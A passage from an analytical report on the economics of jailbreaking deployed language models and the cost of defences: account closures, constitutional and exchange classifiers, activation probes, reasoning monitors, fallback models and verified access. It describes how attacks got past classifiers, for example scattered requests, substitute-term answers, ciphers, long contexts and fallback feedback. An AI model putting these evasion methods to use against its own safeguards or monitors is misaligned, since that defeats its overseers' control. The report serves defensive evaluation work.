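Comparing versions of the same model rules out size as an explanation for differences in security. After Tulu 3's first stage of safety training, templates got past its safeguards on 50% of requests within ten attempts. For the final version, the figure was 90%, and reaching 50% risk took about half as much compute. The later training, which also aimed to improve other abilities, had apparently weakened the protection. An average over all subjects can also hide large differences. For a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, the compute needed differed about fivefold between harassment and cybercrime, and cybercrime seems to have needed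 less.

An API customer can't run the gradient-based attack on a closed model, but can develop one on an open model and hope it works on the closed one. Ehghaghi and colleagues tried this by developing attacks on Qwen2.5 0.5B and sending them to Qwen3 8B. The attacks succeeded on 15% of requests, and most of that success came early, so using more compute on the small model hardly helped. This method remains untested on closed frontier models.

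### Counting calls instead

Outsiders generally can't calculate how many FLOPs a closed model uses, so *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving every attack the same number of calls to the target model and reporting success at each number of calls up to that limit. Each separately generated answer from the target counts as a call, including a refusal. The paper counts calls to the attacker's own helper model separately because they don't expose the attacker to rate limits or bans.

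In a comparison of 11 attacks with up to 100 calls per request, the ranking depended on how many calls were allowed. Against Llama 3.1 8B, an attack in which a second model searches for better prompts succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, while repeated random changes to the wording succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, the random changes succeeded on 96.0% and the search on 91.5%. A set of eight fixed templates succeeded on an average of 90.7% of requests across five models. Once an attacker has tried all eight, more calls bring no further gain, at least with the model's sampling randomness turned off, as it was in these tests.

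Newer commercial models resisted simple repetition much better. Within 20 calls, random changes succeeded on 7% of requests to GPT-5, 2% to Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12% to Claude Sonnet 4.6. He and colleagues then built a stronger attack by combining techniques that each take little compute. Dividing its average number of calls by its success rate gives the average number of calls per success.

| Model | Success within 20 calls | Average calls per request | Calls per success |
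|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85% | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% | 14.3 | 31.0 |

The reasoning models ran at the highest effort setting available, so high effort alone didn't make the attack expensive. All three models now have stronger successors. The requests also came from a general benchmark, rather than one focused on subjects such as biological weapons, where providers use their strongest classifiers.

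A count of calls doesn't include how much compute the user requests in each one. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, a call with 1,000 input tokens costs about $0.05 if the model writes 1,000 tokens and about $0.41 if it uses 10,000 for reasoning and writing. He et al. acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture token use, prices or the labour of writing templates, and doesn't yet cover attacks spread over a conversation. For a paying customer, the total bill is probably the most useful figure, and an evaluator can calculate it from the calls and tokens together.

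### When accounts cost more than compute

Replacing closed accounts can cost an attacker more than tokens do. The attacker in the earlier example succeeds 2% of the time at $0.05 per attempt, so each success comes with 49 failures on average. If the provider flags every failure and closes an account after ten flags, those failures use up 4.9 accounts. At $20 per new account, the attacker spends $98 on accounts and $2.50 on queries, so computing makes up only about 2.5% of the total.

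More generally,

cost per success = [c + (1 − p) × f × A ÷ k] ÷ p

where c is the cost of an attempt, f is the share of failures that the provider flags, A is the price of an account, and k is the number of flags that closes it. In the example, accounts cost more than queries as long as the provider flags more than about one failure in 40. The classifier can therefore miss most failed attempts and still multiply the attacker's costs.

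Higher reasoning effort can raise an attacker's costs more by lowering the success rate p than by using more tokens, because the attacker loses more accounts. Suppose high effort raises the price of an attempt to $0.41 and halves p to 1%. Queries then cost $41 per success, while the 99 failures use up $198 worth of accounts.

Account closures do much less against a reliable jailbreak. If half of all attempts succeed, the attacker has one failure per success, which means losing $2 worth of accounts and spending $0.10 on queries. The combined attack on GPT-5 needed about 8.5 calls per success, so a ten-flag limit would often have come too late to prevent the first success.

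In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that got past Anthropic's and OpenAI's deployed classifiers, using accounts exempt from bans. The attack on Anthropic's took about $330 and 660,000 queries, or a twentieth of a cent per query, and the attack on OpenAI's took about $210 and 800,000 queries. If Anthropic had flagged one query in ten and applied the invented ten-flag rule, the attacker would have needed 6,600 accounts, which would have cost $132,000, or 400 times as much as the queries.

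The real cost could be much lower or higher than $132,000. Stolen accounts may cost less than $20 each, and a provider might notice thousands of new accounts sending similar text long before each reached its limit. The attacker can also spread the cost over many requests if the finished jailbreak works on more than one, as it did here. But $330 is clearly a poor estimate of what an ordinary customer would have to spend.

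Expert time can also cost more than the queries. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reports that the time AISI needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. At the hypothetical $100 an hour used earlier for a hacking expert, the cost would rise from about $17 to $700. Getting past the safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content.

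Automation moves this labour to the development of the attack. AISI took months to develop its attack on the classifiers, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. At $100 an hour, three 40-hour weeks of this work would cost $12,000. Someone who obtained the finished code would avoid most of that expense, so AISI withheld the code and some details of the method.

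## How much computing the safeguards themselves use

A customer who raises the reasoning effort buys more computing for the main model only. The classifiers that check the conversation usually do a fixed amount of work per token, whatever effort the customer has chosen. The main model might therefore decode a disguised request that a smaller, faster classifier can't.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that no fast filter can close this gap for every possible model. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic way to hide a message so that the puzzle takes little computing to create but a lot to solve. A model that computes for long enough can recover a harmful instruction from such a puzzle and follow it, but a filter that runs much faster can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

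The proof uses a contrived model, as Ball and colleagues acknowledge, and a filter that can't see the model's internals, although a provider can. The result is a good reason to doubt that a fast prompt filter could ever catch everything, but it doesn't show how often real filters fail. Cipher jailbreaks are a weaker version of the same problem, and some that Zhu and colleagues tested got past Anthropic's strongest classifiers.

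### Classifiers trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trains its classifiers. The developers write a "constitution" that lists the kinds of content to allow and to block. A model without refusal training then writes example requests and answers of both kinds. Software varies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreaks. Anthropic then fine-tunes language models to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones. To cover a new threat, the developers change the constitution and generate new examples.

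The system has two classifiers. One reads the whole prompt, and the other scores the answer after every token and stops it as soon as the score crosses a threshold.

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a prototype safeguard whose classifiers were built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they were protecting. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

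A later version used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and much more careful thresholds. In automated tests with questions about chemical weapons, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to less than 5%. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the main model. The human attackers spent their 3,000 hours on the earlier version and never tested the one with the 23.7% overhead. The difference in size may matter, because Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes and found that larger ones caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms.

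The overhead depends heavily on how people use the model. Sharma and colleagues based their estimate on conversations averaging about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens, so about 97% of the text the classifiers read was input. If the main model had also reasoned for 20,000 tokens before each answer, and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, the main model's cost would have been about 5.5 times as high. Classifiers that didn't read the reasoning would do no extra work, so their cost would fall from 23.7% of the main model's to about 4%. If they read all of it, the figure would be about 9%. Customers can reduce the classifiers' share further by raising the effort setting.

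### Judging the answer together with the question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, which the input classifier missed but the model pieced together. They could also have the model answer in substitute terms, which looked harmless to an output classifier that didn't see the question. Two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other.

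Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This increased the compute used by the checks by about 50%, because a Haiku-sized model now had to read the output too. Anthropic then reduced the compute with a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute reads every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a better classifier. In the final system, the first classifier is a probe that reads the main model's internal activations.

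People attacked all four systems. In the table, an attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Compute (previous generation = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
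| Separate input and output classifiers (previous generation) | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The compute figures are relative to the previous classifiers, not to the main model. If those classifiers added about 24% to the main model's compute, the final system adds about 0.8%. This conversion is rough because the previous classifiers in the table aren't exactly the system whose compute use Sharma and colleagues reported.

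Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half the detail of an unprotected model. That is impressive for a system that uses so little compute, but the evidence that it is more secure than its predecessors is weak. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and attackers would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the protected model, some of the questions and the rewards between rounds. The drop in compute use is far too large to be explained by chance variation in testing.

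The rewards may also have failed to attract the most capable attackers. Experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade. AISI's automated attack later also got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers.

### What a cascade saves

If the cheap check costs c₁ per exchange, the costly check costs c₂, and a share p of exchanges goes on to the costly check, then

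average cost per exchange = c₁ + p × c₂

Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. If, for example, a first-stage check uses 1 unit of compute and a second-stage check uses 100, the average is 1 + 0.055 × 100 = 6.5 units, about a fifteenth of the compute needed to run the second-stage check on everything.

The saving depends on the first check using very little compute. In the earlier two-stage cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second classifier on all traffic takes 100 units, the cascade takes 33 + 10 = 43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Passing on less traffic would therefore have saved little, so the next big saving had to come from a first check that used less compute.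 Apart from the cascade, newer classifiers and more efficient software had already cut compute use about threefold.

A cascade also uses more computing on inputs that look suspicious, where it is most likely to be useful. If all of an attacker's attempts look suspicious enough to reach the second stage, the provider uses 101 units on each, compared with an average of 6.5. The customer's effort setting still doesn't affect how much computing the monitor uses.

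The second stage, which uses more computing, never checks attacks that the first stage misses. If the first stage flags 95% of attacks and the second catches 98% of those, the cascade catches 93%. A provider can flag more attacks at the first stage by lowering its threshold, but this also sends more innocent traffic to the second. Doubling the share of traffic sent there from 5.5% to 11% would raise the average computing used in the example from 6.5 to 12 units, which is still low.

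Google DeepMind uses a different rule. The cascade in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) relies on a probe when its score is very low or very high and consults a language model only in between. On requests related to cyberattacks, it made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, which implies that only about 2% of prompts reached Flash. The error bars were wide, and the paper's techniques didn't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the defence.

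### Probes and the main model's own work

A probe uses little compute because it reuses numbers the main model has already calculated. As the model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. A simple probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score for harm. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would take about 377,000 operations per token on a 27-billion-parameter model, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

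In tests on recorded jailbreaks, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaging the two scores worked better than using either alone, apparently because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

A probe uses more computing resources in a real service than its arithmetic suggests. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from the researchers' company, Reflection AI. With 64 simultaneous users on four graphics processors, the probe reduced output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on a separate fifth processor reduced the loss to 0.6%, but it also required 25% more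 hardware, so output per processor was about a fifth lower than without the probe. A provider could presumably share one such processor among several copies of the model.

The probe found 93.1% of the harmful passages in recorded agent sessions, compared with 72.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which read the text. This somewhat overstates the probe's advantage, because the probe also flagged 10.8% of harmless passages, against 7.2% for Kimi K3, and Kimi K3 had no special training for the task. The two scored nearly the same, 94.1% and 92.6%, when they only had to determine whether a session contained any harm. The probe's advantage was in locating the harm, which matters if a provider wants to interrupt an agent at the right moment.

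Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had worked on Beam. The probe would have cut the attack success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, and most of its detections came before the answer began. The attackers had received no feedback from the probe, so they could not adapt to it.

A probe could reduce the asymmetry between model and monitor. When a customer pays for more reasoning, the model produces more activations, and a probe can read all of them with very little extra computation. If the model decodes a disguised request, its activations may reveal the meaning that the prompt hides. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) likewise argues that probes can be harder to bypass than text filters because they are tied to the model's understanding.

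He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, tested part of this idea with five ciphers that Llama 3.1 8B couldn't read. On enciphered text, a probe gave a harmful example a higher score than a harmless one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After they fine-tuned the model to read the ciphers, the same probe, without retraining, did so up to 98.85% of the time, close to its 99.9% on plain text.

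This is strong evidence that a probe on this model detects what the model understands. It doesn't show that longer reasoning has the same effect, because the model learned the ciphers through fine-tuning rather than working them out as it reasoned. The same effect is plausible, though, since a model that deciphers a message in its reasoning chain often writes it out in plain words. A text classifier that reads the chain would benefit in the same way, but it would have to process thousands of extra tokens.

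If the inference holds, a probe would mostly fail on ciphers the model can't read, and those ciphers also leave the attacker with a useless answer. Extra effort that helped the model decode a request would also help the provider detect it, so one factor in the useful-yield formula would fall as the other rose. He and his colleagues caution that they didn't test attackers who design their prompts to fool the probe.

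Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Averaging scores over a long document can mask a short harmful passage, so they had the probe use its highest scores instead. Alfano and colleagues trained on sessions of up to 221,000 tokens, and detection still got worse as the preceding text grew longer, for both probes and text monitors. A customer may therefore be able to hide a harmful request in a long context even if they can't outreason the monitor.

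### Monitors that reason before they judge

Another way to reduce the asymmetry is to let the monitor reason too. OpenAI does this with an internal model called Safety Reasoner, which reads a written policy and reasons about whether the content breaks it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute in some launches. The main benefit is that OpenAI can change the policy without retraining the monitor. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, the open-weight version of this monitor.

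Reasoning can even make a monitor worse when false alarms must be rare. A service with millions of honest users can tolerate very few false alarms, so the useful measure is how much harmful text a monitor catches when it may flag at most, say, 1% of harmless text. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to judge safety with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised overall accuracy, but with false alarms limited to 1%, it cut the share of harmful text caught from 40.0% to 13.8%.

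The reason seems to be overconfidence. In one example, the monitor's estimate of the chance that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. A provider can't filter out such mistakes by raising the threshold, because they score as high as the correct detections. Chegini and colleagues found that combining the scores with and without reasoning kept the strengths of both, though running both takes slightly more compute than reasoning alone.

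Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, found that written reasoning did not improve accuracy. Na trained the same small Llama model on the same data, with and without written reasoning, and the two versions scored 81.35 and 81.42 on a 100-point measure that combines missed harm and false alarms. A smaller classifier that never reasons scored 82.90 with about a hundredth of the computing. When Na had a reasoning monitor redo its reasoning, the majority verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs, which suggests that its verdict was usually fixed before it began reasoning.

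Na points out that the public benchmarks may be too easy to show a benefit from reasoning. They consist mostly of ordinary harmful text, whereas reasoning would help a monitor most with requests that take work to decode. Sharma and colleagues came closer to testing this by including ciphers in their attacks. Their trained Haiku classifiers still blocked more attacks than an untrained Claude 3.5 Sonnet that wrote about 240 tokens of reasoning per check, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of reasoning. Nobody seems to have tested whether a trained monitor catches more disguised requests as its reasoning budget grows, in the way Zaremba and colleagues did for the main model.

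The delay that safeguards add is easier to measure than the computing they use. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), a reasoning monitor took 0.66 seconds per prompt and a similar one without reasoning took 0.07 seconds. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that a monitor that reads both images and text took about 10 seconds with reasoning, while a monitor that gave only a verdict took 0.07 seconds and judged answers more accurately.

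Monitors can avoid much of this delay by doing the intermediate steps in their activations instead of writing them out. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that this cut the time per query from 4.4 to 0.34 seconds, though an ordinary classifier took only 0.11 seconds. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports speed-ups of 11 to 133 times, depending on how many queries the monitor processed at once and whether it gave only a verdict.

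Monitoring long answers takes more compute, because stopping harm early requires the monitor to judge the answer repeatedly as it grows. Suppose the main model writes 2,000 tokens and the monitor reasons for 250 tokens after every 200. The monitor then writes 2,500 tokens, more than the answer contains. If an initial check that uses little compute sent only 5.5% of answers to the monitor, the monitor's average would fall to about 138 tokens per answer, or 7% of the answer's length.

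OpenAI uses this kind of cascade for subjects such as biology, with small, fast classifiers selecting what Safety Reasoner reviews. In some cases, OpenAI runs the review in the background while the user reads the answer. This removes the delay, but the user may read something harmful before the review finishes.

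## How providers can design and test the controls

Providers can also limit misuse by changing the controls they offer. Most of these controls help both attackers and honest customers, so a rule that limits attackers usually limits honest customers too, and sometimes weakens the safeguards.

| Control | What an attacker gains | What the defender gains | Rule that could limit the risk | Cost to legitimate users |
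|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Weaker refusals at low effort on some models; better answers at high effort | More chance to recognise a disguised request or planted instruction at high effort | A minimum amount of safety reasoning on every request | Simple requests take longer and cost more |
| Visible reasoning | Secrets or harmful details that the final answer leaves out | More text for monitors to check | Show customers a summary and keep the full text for monitors | Harder debugging and auditing |
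| Context length | Room to spread out a request or supply missing documents | More evidence of what the user wants | Check the whole exchange; require more reasoning on long inputs | Delay, and false alarms caused by pasted files |
| Repeated samples | More chances to get past the safeguards | Failed attempts that point to the account | Count flags for each user; charge for blocked requests | Innocent users pay for some false alarms |
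| Tools | Missing facts, and feedback on what works | A readable record of actions | Check each tool call; isolate the machine that runs it | Interruptions while someone approves an action |
| Agent budget | Time to recover from mistakes and finish long tasks | More turns to monitor | Verify users who want large budgets in risky fields | Identity checks and interrupted jobs |

Some of these rules are already in use. For example, Anthropic's newer classifiers check the whole exchange, and the main providers hide the full reasoning chain. Requiring more reasoning on long inputs is only an idea suggested by the tests on gpt-oss-120b, and requiring verification for large agent budgets is also a proposal.

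Tools are especially hard to restrict because customers can run their own. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises developers to review each sensitive tool call before running it, keep audit logs, and block the action if the review system is unavailable. Following this advice helps an honest business control its own agent, but a malicious customer can ignore it. A provider can enforce such rules only on tools that run on its own servers.

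### Minimum and maximum effort

Capping reasoning effort for all users would stop attackers from raising it to get more capability, but it could also weaken refusals. According to Anthropic, a Claude model at medium effort might skip thinking on simple queries. A dangerous request can look simple, especially if it is disguised, and a model that skips thinking may miss the danger.

The cap reduces misuse only if it lowers the attacker's capability by a larger factor than it raises the chance of bypass. The tests of o1-preview and of the jailbroken Claude Opus 4.6 suggest it might not. If both results held for one model, a cap could roughly double the chance of bypass and cut capability by only about 26%, giving an attacker about 50% more working answers per attempt. The results come from different models and subjects, so this calculation only illustrates how a cap could increase misuse.

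A cap on an agent's total tokens is less likely to have this side effect, because the model can still reason at length before each decision. It could also remove much more capability, since no model in AISI's tests finished the simulated company network with fewer than 30 million tokens. But a customer could save the agent's notes and continue in a new session, so the provider would have to count tokens across the whole account. The cap would also restrict honest customers with long programming jobs.

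A provider could set a minimum amount of safety reasoning that users can't lower. The model would first consider whether it should help, and the user's effort setting would apply only to the work that followed. Claude Fable 5 is probably the closest existing example. Its thinking stays on at all five effort levels, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a report on the model's release. But the model adjusts how much it thinks, so it may not check every request for misuse.

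At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, 500 tokens of safety reasoning would cost 2 cents, adding about 42% to the cost of a 4.8-cent exchange. If the provider required this reasoning only on the 5.5% of traffic that Anthropic's first-stage probe flagged as suspicious, the average added cost would be about a tenth of a cent per exchange.

Nobody seems to have tested such a minimum on a commercial model. It might do little on models like the small ones Ri and colleagues studied, which mostly decided whether to refuse before they began reasoning. A minimum would also have to make the model reason about possible misuse, not only the task.

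### Access for verified users

Trusted-access programmes give approved customers models or permissions that the public can't get. OpenAI's programme for defensive cybersecurity, Daybreak, has two tiers. This table, based on OpenAI's description, shows how each tier treats some of the company's models.

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
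| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Individuals can apply for Blue, but Red is normally only for organisations. Approved customers still get the standard safeguards unless they turn Daybreak on for a request, which reduces the damage from careless use of an approved account. They are not allowed to pass this access on to their own customers.

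Anthropic takes a similar approach with two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model without some of the restrictions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that organisations can get the Mythos version only through the company's verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences. The two versions cost the same per token, so an attacker can't get the less restricted one by paying more.

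The companies have opened these programmes to different extents. In April 2026, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while only about 40 organisations were getting access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic later extended its programme to about 150 more organisations.

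Verification burdens honest users. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, an individual needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, and the programme isn't available in every region. The key is a sensible requirement because a verified account is worth stealing. Some security researchers will still have work blocked after approval. The checks can also grant access wrongly, and OpenAI has had to remove access from some individual accounts because of a technical error in its verification process.

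These programmes restrict models and adjust refusals, but their published terms don't tie reasoning effort or token budgets to verification. Adding that link for single questions would probably help little. The provider would first have to recognise that a question belonged to a risky field, and could then refuse it or send it to a weaker model. Either would usually remove more capability than lowering the effort setting.

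Verifying customers before allowing large budgets makes more sense for agents. A single step in a cyberattack can look like ordinary network administration, so a provider may be unsure whether a run is an attack even after reading much of it. The provider could ask an unverified customer for identification once a run reaches, say, 10 million tokens. This would interrupt some legitimate security work, and nobody has published a test of how many attacks it would stop.

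### Limits after a flag, and monitoring across requests

A provider can leave the controls unchanged until a customer acts suspiciously. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes such a system for GPT-5. When an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the organisation loses access to the model.

A week can be enough time for an automated attack. AISI's attack on Anthropic's classifiers took 660,000 queries, which fit into seven days at about 1.1 queries per second. Errors might slow an attacker down. OpenAI's newer cybersecurity checks can also suspend access as soon as suspicious activity crosses a threshold. If a business gives each user a separate identifier, OpenAI can suspend the user responsible, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, it may suspend the whole organisation.

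Flags could also trigger milder responses than suspension. For example, the provider could send the next few requests to a slower monitor, require more safety reasoning, or reduce the agent's remaining budget. Honest customers would mostly keep the full range of settings. These responses are proposals, and they fail against an attack that never triggers a flag.

Monitoring across requests can reveal a task that a customer has divided into harmless-looking questions, but the provider has to keep the questions long enough to compare them. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic launched those models with mandatory 30-day retention of all traffic. This is a serious problem for a hospital or law firm that can't leave its data with a supplier. Anthropic is developing a system that runs the monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

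An attacker can also divide the task among several accounts. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that checking customers' identities is harder for ordinary model use than for large training jobs, because providers handle enormous numbers of small, automated requests. Verification makes extra accounts harder to open, which should make monitoring across requests more effective. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published figures on how many divided tasks its monitoring catches.

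### Hidden and summarised reasoning

Hiding the reasoning chain stops attackers from reading harmful text in it. In the tests on four open models, counting the reasoning as well as the answer raised the average rate of unsafe responses from 10.8% to 16.3%. The difference roughly measures what hiding the chain can prevent. It isn't clear how much a summary of the chain leaks, since that depends on what the provider leaves in it.

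Customers might try to recover the hidden text by asking the model to repeat it in the answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that classifiers on several Claude models block such requests. The classifiers can also block an innocent request, such as one asking the model to fill in a "reasoning" field before its answer. Developers can still ask for a short explanation or read the summary.

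Providers can hide a model's reasoning from customers and still show it to auditors. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi recommends logging full reasoning traces in high-risk uses and letting auditors read them on request. The logs would help auditors only if the written reasoning reflected how the model reached its answer, which researchers can't yet guarantee. The logs would also be an attractive target for theft.

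### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

Anthropic didn't want to withhold Claude Fable 5 from everyone until its biology and cybersecurity classifiers were precise, so when it released the model in June 2026, it blocked requests on these subjects very broadly and offered answers from the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that when the classifier stops Fable 5, the system runs the same request on Opus 4.8, which can continue from a partly written answer. API customers get a refusal unless they have turned this fallback on.

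Anthropic has published more about the burden this system places on honest users than about its effect on attackers. At launch, Anthropic said fallbacks happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Forrester. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable 5 still didn't answer requests about virology, toxicology or molecular design, so it remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

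Safeguards now reduce performance only slightly on some scientific work. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks for agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and the less restricted Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. These scores are averages across many subjects, so the reduction could be far larger for a virologist.

How much an attacker loses depends on the gap between the two models. For Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists Opus 5 as the fallback for biology and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. Scores for the newer Opus 5.5 show how quickly such a gap can close. All models in this table ran at their highest available effort.

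| Test | Mythos 5.2 | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 76.3% | 61.7% | 67.6% |
| Finding known software flaws (CVE Rediscovery) | 89.6% | 78.3% | 81.3% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 85.1% | 79.1% | 82.6% |

Opus 5.5 beat Mythos 5.1, a model Anthropic restricts to vetted organisations, on all three tests, and reached 89% to 97% of Mythos 5.2's scores. If Anthropic sent flagged requests to Opus 5.5 and an attacker got past that model's own safeguards, the attacker would lose little capability from the switch. A provider therefore has to choose the fallback model separately for each subject and reconsider the choice whenever it releases a new model.

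An attacker may also compensate for a weaker model by using more tokens. On AISI's simulated network, a tenfold larger token budget helped almost as much as 18 months of model progress. Anthropic lets API customers who choose their own fallback model set its reasoning and output limits separately. Limiting the total token budget after a switch to the fallback model would keep attackers from easily regaining capability this way, without affecting customers whose requests the classifier never flags.

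A switch can also help an attacker more than a plain refusal would. Suppose the stronger model complies whenever the classifier doesn't flag the request. The useful yield is then

yield = (1 − f) × C₁ + f × b × C₂

where f is the share of attempts that the classifier flags, b is the chance that the weaker model complies, and C₁ and C₂ are the chances that help from the stronger and weaker models works. Suppose, using invented numbers, that f is 95%, b is 10%, C₁ is 60% and C₂ is 40%. The stronger model contributes 3.0 percentage points and the weaker one 3.8, so switching more than doubles the yield compared with refusing. The fallback model needs strong safeguards of its own.

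Fallbacks also reveal the classifier's decision, because each response is labelled with the model that wrote it. Automated attacks can use this feedback to learn which changes to a request get past the classifier. Anthropic originally made Fable 5 less effective on some AI-development requests without telling the user. After an outcry, it apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and made those fallbacks visible too, as Willison reports on a technology blog. Hidden degradation gives attackers less feedback, but it also gives honest customers worse answers without explaining why.

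Anthropic has since made mass attempts somewhat more expensive. At launch, requests that the classifier blocked before any output were free. By September, Anthropic charged for blocked requests involving biology, AI development or attempts to extract reasoning, where it measured few false alarms, but not for those involving cybersecurity. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request of 500 tokens would cost half a cent. If a classifier blocked all 660,000 queries in an attack like AISI's, the total would be only $3,300, so closing accounts would probably deter an attacker much more.

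### A test procedure

Evaluators can miss the most dangerous setting if they test only one or two. In this example with invented numbers, both the lowest and highest settings look safer than the default.

| Effort | Chance of bypass | Capability after bypass | Useful yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 12% | 30% | 3.6% |
| Default | 8% | 55% | 4.4% |
| Highest | 5% | 70% | 3.5% |

If the user can get past the safeguards at the lowest setting and then switch to the highest, the yield could reach 8.4% (0.12 × 0.70). A thorough test would therefore go roughly as follows:

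1. Choose the lowest, default and highest settings for effort, context length and agent budget, along with any changes that users can make during a conversation.
2. Send harmful requests through each jailbreak at each setting, with the safeguards on. Record separately whether the model refused, a classifier blocked the exchange, a fallback model answered, or the requested model complied.
3. Give the model tasks with known answers, plainly and through the same jailbreaks, at the same settings. Have experts check a sample of the harmful answers as well.
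4. Multiply the chance of bypass by the capability for each combination, and report the highest result as well as the average.
5. Plot both measures against the number of attempts, the tokens used and the cost.

Zhu and colleagues did part of this by measuring classifier evasion separately from retained capability. AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking evaded the deployed classifier on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests, depending on the Claude model, and reduced capability by less than 5%. Multiplying the lowest evasion rate by the lowest retained capability (0.92 × 0.95) gives at least 87% of the plain model's performance. The complex ciphers evaded the classifier 52% to 92% of the time and reduced capability by about a third, which gives only 35% to 61%.

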